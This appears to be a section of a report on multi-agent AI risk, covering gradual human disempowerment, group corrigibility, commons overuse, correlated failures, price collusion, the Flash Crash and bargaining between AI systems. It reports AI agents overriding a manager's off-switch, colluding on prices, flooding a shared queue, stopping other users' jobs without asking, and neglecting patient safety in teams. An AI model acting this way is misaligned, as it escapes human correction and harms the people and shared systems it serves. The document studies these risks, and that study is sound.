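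Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited the damage it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from texts could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies would imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

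States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Rulers who live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive in a similar way if they draw their revenue from AI companies and machines do the policing.

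Norway is a partial counterexample, since it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, which is encouraging for countries that have them now. But Norway still needs people to staff its police, courts and ministries, so its history does not show how a government would behave if it could run without them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that although the state can correct the economy and the public can correct the state, they can also influence one another in harmful ways. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. Even a good economic remedy may create a political problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, it would prevent poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government would now live on its payments,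 so it would have leverage over them and less reason to fear them.

The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food or shelter, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because it is not profitable to maintain the supply chains that keep people alive. Only absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction. It is harder to believe than relative disempowerment, because it requires people not only to stop being useful but also to lose their property, public support and means of feeding themselves.

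### Later models and the missing opposition

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes parts of this argument more precise by describing a chain of events in which capable AI becomes widely used, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The paper places much of the risk management late in this chain, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. This fits Critch's view, since changing a single AI system would not give displaced people an income.

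Sienicki and Sienicki score human influence from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong and effective influence. The score reflects people's practical ability to set objectives, challenge decisions and change how AI is used, so a country scores low if its parliament still meets but can do none of these things. A single score doesn't show how influence is distributed, so a country where fifty owners control everything might score as high as one where millions of people each have a say.

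*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that before people compete with autonomous AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who have AI assistants. If people with assistants work faster but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even if every firm kept a full staff, so headcount would be a poor measure of human control.

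Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more basic criticism that in the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička finds a similar gap in a formal model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI systems improve themselves with no outside disturbance except limited resources. People act on their expectations, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most powerful systems exist.

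This is a good criticism of any claim that the slide is inevitable, but it does less damage to the claim that the slide is possible, because opposition can fail. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. Timing probably matters most, because general strikes and mutinies work only while employers need workers and armies need soldiers. If wages rise before they collapse, many people will have little reason to object during the years when their objections would be most effective.

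### Whether aligning each system is enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the main objection to the production web soon after Critch published it. He asked how shareholders could end up with nothing if every firm's systems were aligned, meaning that they did what their owners wanted. An aligned AI chief executive would explain the danger to the board and help it seek an agreement with other firms. If food ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure food as other systems work to build factories. In his view, the story therefore relies on ordinary misalignment. Critch's wording supports this reading, since the firms' true objectives in the story are opaque products of training that only roughly amount to maximising production.

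Christiano also thinks that looking after people costs too little to decide the competition. Suppose the average investor reinvests 99% of returns and a humane one reinvests 95%, spending the rest on people. Christiano estimated that the humane investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same rate of return, the share falls by less than a third, because the humane investor's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900.

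The result changes if people need to spend much more. An investor who reinvests only half of all returns becomes about 105 times richer while the economy grows 10,000-fold, so their share falls to about 1% of what it was. They can still live comfortably if food and housing stay cheap. But if the price of land rises as fast as the economy grows, they can afford only about a hundredth as much land as before. People who own nothing and live on wages have no returns to reinvest. Christiano's argument is therefore strong for owners and anyone they support, but weaker for everyone else.

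Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In Critch's scenario, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive and corrects it. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to carry on, and it obeys. Every board would like all firms to keep the meetings, but a firm that was alone in keeping them would fall behind its competitors, and antitrust law makes it harder for firms to agree to keep them. Critch adds that firms find it easier to agree on something simple, such as raising production, than on something as hard to define as human values. Critch would therefore rather see additional researchers work on bargaining between companies and states than on alignment.

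Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owner content today while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. This part of the dispute is partly about words, since both agree that the boards lose out and that a bargain would save them. They disagree more substantially about how much it costs to stay in control, which is the $2 in the insurance example. Hardly any firms will fail because they check their AI systems if a system can give a full and honest account of itself in a few minutes, but many will if a proper check takes experts several weeks.

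Another researcher, Carl Shulman, pointed out that the boards would not have to reach the bargain by themselves. A handful of governments could impose a slowdown, and honest AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that the leaders too were going to die. This is probably the best argument against extinction by this route. It is weaker against a slow loss of human influence, because the loss may never look like an emergency in any one year, and some leaders may gain from it.

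Good advice could also come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some problems will arise before aligned superintelligent AI exists to help with them, and that some solutions are feasible only if people start early. For example, companies and states are more likely to agree to share power while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

### Systems that each accept correction

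Corrigibility is a more modest aim than full alignment. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of individually corrigible systems need not be corrigible as a group.

They build on a game for a single AI system, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The system can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It is unsure how much the action is worth to the person, so waiting is useful, because the person can block a harmful action. But the person sometimes errs, and approves an action worth u with probability

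e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more errors. If β is 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. Suppose the system's estimate of the action's worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The system is then willing to wait exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. In other words, it defers if it is uncertain enough and the person is reliable enough.

Agrawal and colleagues then put two such systems in one firm, each in charge of an advertising campaign. A single manager knows what each campaign would really earn but chooses with the same kind of error. Each system expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. If both campaigns run, the firm earns 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table shows the payoff each system expects, with system 1 first.

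| | System 2 launches | System 2 waits | System 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **System 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **System 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 scraps its campaign, system 1 does better to wait (0.49 against 0.48). The same holds with the roles reversed, so each system is corrigible on its own. But if both wait, system 1 can gain by launching (0.41 against 0.39), and system 2 then does better to launch as well (0.10 against 0.03). The only stable outcome in pure strategies is that both launch and override the manager. Each launches because the manager might otherwise approve only the other campaign.

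The two systems have the same interests, since both receive whatever the firm earns, and differ only in what they believe. The problem disappears if the value of running both campaigns is exactly the sum of their separate values, because then neither campaign affects what the other is worth. Small departures from this can bring the problem back. With σ and β still equal to 1, a system acts if it expects its action to be worth more than 0.5, so one that expects 0.4 is willing to wait when alone. If taking both actions adds a bonus of 0.15 and the other system is certain to act, the first system expects its own action to be worth 0.55, so it acts.

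An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues has an example closer to competition between states. Two countries' cyber-defence systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each country gets 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each side does best by matching what the other does, so both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. Each system would wait if the other were switched off.

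These examples partly support Christiano. Both countries would prefer to wait, so honest communication between their systems could be enough for both to do so, and the advertising systems might launch nothing if they could compare their evidence. Agrawal and colleagues rule out such exchanges by assuming that the systems choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and do not update their beliefs. Even alone, each advertising system only barely prefers to wait, and in the model the systems can override the manager's switch, which a better-built switch might prevent. Still, the proof shows that a developer cannot conclude that a group of systems will accept correction just because each one does when tested separately. Agrawal and colleagues expect greater difficulties when several people with different interests each have their own systems.

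### How far organisations have handed over decisions

As of late 2026, there is clearer evidence that organisations are giving AI systems work than about how much authority those systems have. Reid and colleagues described agents in August that carry out tasks for organisations, but these examples don't show who sets the budgets, chooses the suppliers or can stop the systems. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that automated systems made only a small share of economic choices, in areas such as product recommendations, trading and logistics.

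Simulations give mixed evidence on whether AI systems could run whole businesses. The leading models made large profits in Andon Labs' vending test, but many of the AI-run businesses in *Claude Coke* went bankrupt. Both results are weak evidence about whether AI could run a company with staff, lawsuits and a factory. All this is consistent with the early stage of the production web, in which software takes over tasks and firms feel pressure to adopt it, but it falls far short of a network of companies that can operate without people.

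Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital. They also note that firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so people may lose the ability to do a job before AI systems have fully taken it over. An organisation could check for this by switching off its AI systems for a week and seeing whether staff can still do the work.

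## Mismanagement of shared resources and systems

A company whose staff can work without AI may still depend on things that no company controls alone, such as a fishery, a power grid or a stock exchange. AI systems can ruin these without trying to harm anyone. They may use a resource faster than it recovers, all make the same mistake at once, react to one another too fast for people to intervene, or each leave a problem for another system to solve.

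### Overuse

Suppose five fishing companies share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and each company lets an AI system decide how much to catch. After every harvest the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes. If each system takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the fishing can go on for ever. If each takes 12, the fish are gone in the third round.

| Round | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After doubling |
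|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The five systems catch 160 tonnes before the lake is empty. If each had caught 10 tonnes a round, they would have caught 150 tonnes in the same three rounds and 50 in every later round, so their total would have passed 160 tonnes in round four.

A smaller excess is harder to notice. The stock replaces itself exactly when it is twice the total catch. If it is smaller than that, the shortfall doubles every round. A total catch of 51 tonnes needs a stock of 102, so a lake that starts with 100 tonnes is 2 short, and the shortfall grows to 64 tonnes after five rounds. The lake still holds 98 tonnes after the first round and looks healthy, but it is empty in the sixth.

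A capable system may overfish even if it can do this arithmetic. Suppose one system takes 12 tonnes and the other four take 10 each. The fish stock then recovers to only 96 tonnes, and the five systems have to catch 46 tonnes instead of 50 in the next round to bring it back to 100. If they share that loss equally, each gives up 0.8 tonnes, so the system that overfished gains 2 tonnes and loses 0.8. A single owner of the lake would gain 2 tonnes and lose 4, and so would not overfish. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, and it has the same structure as the case of the two firms that skip their safety tests.

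*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of language models on this problem. It used the same lake, along with a pasture and a river that follow the same mathematics. Five copies of a model chose their catches in private, saw what the others had taken, and then talked. Most of the fifteen models never kept the resource going for twelve months, and many exhausted it in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53% of runs. Conversation reduced overuse by 21%, and the agents also did better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. But when a newcomer with a purely selfish goal joined a group that had already learned restraint, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33%.

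Newer models do better when there is plenty to share, but they still struggle with scarcity. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the lake where an agent that can't obtain seven units of fish a round drops out for good. With a lake of 100 units, the fishery lasted twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs, and nobody starved in 52.5%. When the agents could also write and vote on binding rules, the share without starvation rose to 75%, although this gain was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests.

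Rehm then let the lake shrink until it could yield only 28 units a round, while five agents needed 35. Rules hardly helped, and only 2.5% of runs avoided starvation. Adding a reserve of 100 units that the agents could share out by law raised this to 27.5%. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, but across all the lakes they passed only 1.6% of the proposals that identified who would be removed. None of these models was among the strongest of late 2026, and the simulation's rules differ too much from GovSim's to compare scores directly.

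AI agents have also depleted a shared resource when they could have avoided doing so by using less. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity supply running. The copies could not communicate, but each could cut its own demand. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all of them drained it too far and later had less electricity. Yet Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they had valued each following round at 95% of the present one. The models were therefore more short-sighted than selfish agents need to be. This is encouraging because it may be easier to make a system look further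 ahead than to make it care about its rivals.

Group size and the balance of power among agents also affect the outcome. In a similar game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), agents of equal power kept the shared pool nearly full, while pools in which some agents had power over others collapsed earlier and more often. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copied whichever combination of model and instructions earned more. When agents played in groups of 64, selfish instructions took over and everyone ended up poorer. This may be because an agent bears less of the harm from its own overuse in a larger group. In the lake example, an agent that takes 2 tonnes too much loses 0.8 tonnes in the next round if five agents share the loss, but only about 0.06 tonnes if 64 do.

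Willis and colleagues also point to a real case in which AI crawlers (programs that download training data) knocked small code-hosting websites offline by sending them too many requests. But people have often avoided ruining shared resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities whose members kept fisheries and pastures productive by watching one another and punishing overuse. AI systems could work under similar rules if somebody can enforce them.

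### Identical mistakes

Failures are correlated if one makes others more likely. Suppose 100 cities each use an AI system to run their water supply, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a severe heatwave. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 cities lose their water together is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If every city runs the same model with the same instructions and data, that chance could be as high as 1 in 100. If the cities are divided among four unrelated models, it could be as high as 1 in 100 million. On average one city loses its water in all three cases, so a regulator who looked only at the average failure rate would not see the difference.

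Copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Another group played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk between rounds. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which reduced their total reward. Copies can also all cooperate, as some did in the token game described earlier, but the danger is that what is in effect one decision determines the result for the whole group.

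In the most extreme case, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. It makes sense for a single agent to ask more often, because that improves its chance of being next, but if every agent asks twice as often, the load doubles and no agent's chance improves.

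Good information doesn't necessarily solve this, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found with two simulated servers. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. In the last round nine agents each had a job to submit, and A could process six jobs while B could process two. If a agents choose A and b choose B, the number of finished jobs is

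min(a, 6) + min(b, 2)

At most eight jobs can go through, for example when seven agents choose A and two choose B. Ezaki and colleagues told the agents both that a recovery would last and that A had just completed a job. In all 24 trials of this kind with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents then chose A, so six jobs went through and B was unused. Any one agent would have been certain to succeed if it had chosen B instead, but had only a two-in-three chance at A. The information still reduced Haiku's missed deadlines from about 30% to 19%, but all five models in the study left some capacity unused after receiving it.

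Small differences between agents can stop them from all choosing the same resource. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. When the numbers within a group differed, agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread across the servers and completed more jobs than when the numbers were identical. A label may not be enough if the agents have no way to act on it. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model had to collect coloured balls without communicating, and neither got a ball if both reached for the same one. With random variation switched off, the pairs never finished, even when one copy was labelled "leader" and the other "follower". Yuan and colleagues then told each agent to work out from its role and the scene which part of the job was its own. Across several such tasks, this approach succeeded 99.6%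 of the time, compared with 71.1% when each agent tried to predict the other. The approach also nearly doubled the total catch in GovSim.

Anthropic acknowledges that agents in real use will differ more than those in these experiments, because they will have different owners, histories and developers. But agents from different developers may provide less protection than the four unrelated models in the water example. Yuan and colleagues note that even distinct language models produce strikingly similar outputs, and systems that read the same weather forecast or price feed will share its errors whatever model they use.

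### Matching prices and a route to stagnation

Similar behaviour can also replace competition with collusion, which can harm the wider economy that the systems share.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where every seller paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers should undercut one another until the price is barely above 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board that listed them. Collusion means keeping the common price well above cost. Matching prices alone do not prove it, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same if they competed fiercely.

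Fast reactions help sellers keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose five sellers charge 15 for goods that cost them 10, and share 100 customers a day equally. Each makes a profit of 100 a day. If one cuts its price to 14 and the others take a day to notice, it serves all 100 customers and makes 400 that day. If the others match the cut immediately, it keeps its 20 customers and makes 80. AI systems that check prices every second therefore have little reason to cut them, which may help explain the higher margins at the German petrol stations.

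Collusion could lead to stagnation by reducing the reward for improvement. Suppose one of the five sellers discovers how to make the goods for 8. In a competitive market where the price is 10, it can charge slightly less, serve every customer and earn nearly 200 a day, up from nothing. In the cartel, it saves 2 on each of its 20 customers, so the discovery adds only 40 a day. Rivals could also match the prices of a newcomer with a better product until it ran out of money. If AI systems set prices, made investments and controlled supplies in most industries, and all of them had learned not to disturb one another, companies might stop developing new products without anyone deciding that they should.

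Collusion between AI systems could lead to stagnation, but this is probably unlikely. A cartel's members still gain from lower costs, and they have larger profits to spend on research. Universities, armies and governments also develop technology for reasons that have little to do with prices. Human cartels also tend to break down. In the 1920s the leading makers of light bulbs agreed to limit the life of a bulb to 1,000 hours, but their cartel ended within about fifteen years. Collusion could cause permanent stagnation only if it covered the whole world, kept out newcomers, and survived every change of government and every replacement of the AI systems involved.

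### Reactions too fast to interrupt

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either movement. The Flash Crash is the best-documented case of automated systems harming a shared system by reacting to one another. The systems involved were ordinary trading programs that followed fixed rules, so the case is evidence about the speed of automated systems but not about the judgement of modern AI.

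The flash crash began when an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program was meant to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then began trading them with one another. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports in *The Five-Second Pause* that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, while their net purchases came to only about 200. The selling program treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more, but hardly any of this volume came from investors who wanted to keep what they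 bought. If trading had continued at that pace for a full minute, the program would have had to sell about 10,000 contracts in the following minute, nearly four times its average rate until then.

No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern as on the three previous days. These traders and the other short-term traders together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, while 75,000 were for sale.

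At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no sale could go through, and the market reopened with an auction. The pause broke the loop because, without sales, prices could not fall further and set off more selling. It also gave buyers time to notice that the contracts had become cheap for no good reason. Since all trading in this contract took place on one exchange, no program could avoid the halt by trading it elsewhere.

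The halt did not cover individual shares. Many firms had already shut down their trading systems, some because they feared that the price data were faulty. This precaution was sensible for each firm, but so many took it at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Shares in Accenture, a large consultancy, fell from about $40 to one cent, while those in the auction house Sotheby's jumped from about $33 to $99,999.99. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08 p.m.

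In June the regulators extended the remedy to individual shares. Under the new rules, every American exchange had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke. A pause works best when the panic is a mistake, since it can't bring buyers back if the companies really have lost their value.

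MacKenzie cautions that automated trading may be no more dangerous than the human trading it replaced. It has made shares cheaper to trade, and most of the studies he reviewed suggest it makes prices steadier. Fast systems can therefore do better than people nearly every day and still cause a kind of accident that people could not have caused.

### Responsibility that nobody takes

Slower systems can fail because each agent does its own part and none looks after the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average,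 but no program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents than with one such agent working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. Stronger models did not always make worse teams, however. In a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

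Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in emergencies when others are present. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but explained the gap in the news task less well. An agent that keeps to its assigned module is following instructions. Developers usually want this, because an agent that changes other people's work without permission can also be dangerous.

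Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to make one agent the safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program. A similar arrangement worked best in a set of consulting tasks. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models might respond differently.

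The members of these teams shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person. It compared giving everyone their own agent with having a single coordinating agent serve them all, across 77 scenarios and with five models from three developers. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with agents that could message one another.

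| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers merging code before a deadline | Value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic, with facts arriving in several calls | Patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

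In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The failures had different causes. When the number of groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped other people's jobs without asking, which is closer to the sabotage that Anthropic saw when it gave agents opposing orders. At the clinic, agents often had the facts but did not use them. For 80% of the patients whom the Opus 5 agents failed in the scattered-facts cases, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end. The personal assistants usually sent the request to the right agent, but that agent often completed the booking before reading the message.

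The fix that worked depended on the cause of the failure. Adding a team lead improved the use of the computing budget in groups of every size, and with clear instructions to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single coordinator. At the clinic, telling Opus 5 agents to book same-day appointments for urgent patients before ending the call, and to use information from relatives, raised their success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's rate was 84.3%. For the personal assistants, adding a lead made no real difference. When the booking software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45% when they were rerun without this rule.

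These remedies take few resources, but somebody has to be able to impose them, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to where agents from many owners meet without a common organiser. Putting one coordinator in charge of everything would prevent overuse and settle who is responsible, but an error by that system would affect everybody at once, as in the cities that use the same model to run their water systems.

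### What a worldwide failure would require

All of these failures were local, brief or simulated. To threaten the world's food, power or finance, AI systems would need the authority to operate pumps and switches and make payments, not just advise the people who do. A failure would also have to affect many regions at once. A blackout can't spread from North America to Europe, because no power line joins their grids. Both could lose power on the same day only through something they share, such as a control model, a faulty software update or a false forecast.

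The failure would also have to outlast people's reserves. If a region stores enough food for R days and loses a fraction f of its supply, the stores last R/f days. With 90 days of food, a region that loses 30% of its supply has 300 days to fix the problem, while one that loses everything has 90. A fault that engineers can repair in a week will not cause a famine in either case, provided lorries can still deliver the food. Reserves protect people only as long as companies keep paying for them, and a firm under pressure to cut costs may see them as waste.

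Finance is the most exposed of the three to fast reactions, but its losses are the easiest to undo. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices, and a stock market can close for several days without anyone going hungry. A long failure of everyday payments would be much worse, because shops and hauliers could not buy food or fuel even if both were plentiful.

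Food supplies are more vulnerable to slow overuse. AI systems that managed farms for the highest yield could drain groundwater or wear out soil over decades. Governments would have time to act, but there might be damage that no pause could reverse. In the lake model, a stock of 20 tonnes can recover if people fish less, but a stock of zero cannot, because the fish stock grows by doubling.

Electricity supply is probably the weakest point. Shutting down a grid for safety, as an exchange halts trading, would itself cause a blackout. Water pumps, refrigeration, payment systems and the data centres that run AI systems all depend on electricity. If AI systems ran the grids and failed in many countries at once, engineers would have to restart the grids by hand, with little help from neighbouring countries and possibly after years of having no reason to practise.

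## Conflict between AI systems

An AI system could also deliberately black out a power grid to cripple a rival that depends on it. Such an attack is harder to explain than neglect or overuse. Two capable systems should foresee that a fight would destroy part of what both want, so they should be able to estimate who would win, divide the prize accordingly and avoid the damage. Anyone who expects AI systems to fight needs to explain what would prevent that deal.

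### Why there is usually a better deal than war

Political scientists face the same puzzle about states. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, two rational states have a settlement available that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose systems A and B dispute a prize worth 100 to each of them, such as control of a group of data centres. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize, and each side loses 10 whatever the outcome. On average A gets 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B gets 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both would therefore do better by splitting the prize so that A gets between 50 and 70 and B gets the rest.

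In general, let p be A's chance of winning, V the value of the prize, and a and b what fighting costs A and B. Both sides prefer a deal to war if A's share lies between

pV − a and pV + b

The range is as wide as the combined cost of the fight. The table shows how it changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think A has a 60% chance; fighting costs each side 10 | 50 | 70 | Yes |
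| A thinks its chance is 90%; B thinks it is 60% | 80 | 70 | No |
| Fighting costs each side 50 | 10 | 100 | Yes, almost any split |
| Fighting costs each side 1 | 59 | 61 | Yes, barely |
| Keeping the peace costs each side 12 | 62 | 58 | No |

More destructive wars leave more room for agreement, which is a reason to doubt that AI systems would fight a war that ruined both sides. But this depends only on the losses that A and B care about. A system with backup copies in other countries may lose little if its computers are destroyed, and if it gives no weight to civilian deaths, it might lose only 1 from a war that kills millions. Systems that care about people would have much more reason to settle, even if their owners' interests conflicted.

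*The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, lists the case in the last row as "costs of peace". Suppose a war would cost A and B a total of 20 and end their need for defences. If each must otherwise spend 12 on defences to keep an agreement safe, peace costs them 24, more than the war would. AI systems that constantly searched one another's software for weaknesses could make peace expensive in this way.

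### Hidden strength

In the second row, A's overconfidence rules out a deal because A expects 80 from fighting and B will concede no more than 70. A deal would still be possible if A put its chance of winning as high as 80%, since the two sides' combined losses from fighting offset a difference of up to 20 percentage points between their estimates.

Fearon points out that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it, which limits how much talking can help. A would claim a 90% chance of winning even if it were weak, so B learns little from the claim. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. If A's advantage is a secret flaw in B's software, A can't demonstrate the flaw without giving B the chance to repair it.

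War can follow even if neither side is overconfident. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and only B knows whether its losses from fighting would be 10 or 2. B will accept a share of 30 if they would be 10, but will insist on 38 if they would be 2. A can make one final demand. It can guarantee peace by demanding 62, or it can demand 70 and risk a war that is worth only 50 to it. If A is 75% sure that B's losses would be 10, demanding 70 brings A 65 on average, so A makes that demand and accepts a one-in-four chance of war.

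AI systems might be better than governments at sharing information about how they would behave in a war and who would be likely to win. One system's inspectors could run a copy of the other to see how it behaves, which is impossible with a human general. A neutral computer could also simulate the war using both sides' real plans and publish only each side's odds of winning. This would work only if each side believed that the copy it inspected was the system it would face, and that the simulation was accurate.

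Current AI systems are hard to inspect in this way. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and broadly human-level AI. He concludes that information failures are especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the systems' workings are hard to interpret, and AI systems and people analyse information differently. The first two problems also arise when one AI system tries to assess another, but the third may be smaller between similar models.

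AI systems seem to be getting harder to fool. Anthropic had models choose routes through a simulated world using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The models were not told that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so true reports eventually contradicted the lies. When the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while that of the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%. A rival's lie about a secret weapon would be harder to detect, because there may be no honest source to contradict it.

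### Promises and threats

Even if A and B agree about who would win, they may fight because one of them can't be trusted to keep a promise later. Suppose B knows that A will be much stronger next year, with a 90% chance of winning, and that they will make their final division then. A will accept no less than 80 out of 100 next year, so B can hope for at most 20. If they fight today, B expects 30 and A expects 50. Both would do better if A kept a promise to take only 65 next year, leaving B 35. But once A is stronger, it gains by breaking that promise, so B attacks now.

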